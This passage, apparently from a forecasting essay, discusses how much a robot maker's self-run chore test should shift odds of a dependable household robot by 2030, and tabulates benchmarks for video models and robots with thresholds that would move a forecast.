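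A forecaster who takes Figure's results at face value might think they were 60 percent likely if a dependable household robot is coming by 2030 and 30 percent likely if it isn't. The results would then double her odds that such a robot is coming. But the chores were familiar and the seller ran the test, so good results were more likely even if no such robot is coming. If she raises the 30 percent to about 45 for these reasons, her odds rise by only a third.

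### What to watch

The thresholds in the last column are matters of judgement, so a forecaster should fix them before the next results come out.

| Quantity | Present value | Change that should move a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Video: tasks done correctly in every frame | Below 30% for Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 in late 2025 (*Beyond the Last Frame*) | Above 80% in one attempt, on newly invented tasks |
| Video: benefit of examples on reasoning tasks | Within the margin of error on 50 tasks (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | A clear gain that grows with each added example |
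| Video: tracing edges | 0.77 from the best of ten attempts, against 0.90 for a specialist (Wiedemer and colleagues) | 0.90 in a single attempt |
| Robots: familiar chores completed in new homes | 56% of 420 trials, in Figure's own test (Salvador) | 90% in homes that outsiders choose |
| Robots: unfamiliar chores | Some need a person to coach each step (Ai and colleagues) | Half completed without coaching or new data |
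| Robots: predictions from error curves | A steady trend over 20,000 hours of video (Nvidia) | A published forecast of a larger model's success rate that proves right |
| Robots: data each customer must supply | Recordings of the customer's own task (Physical Intelligence) | Businesses routinely using a model with instructions alone |
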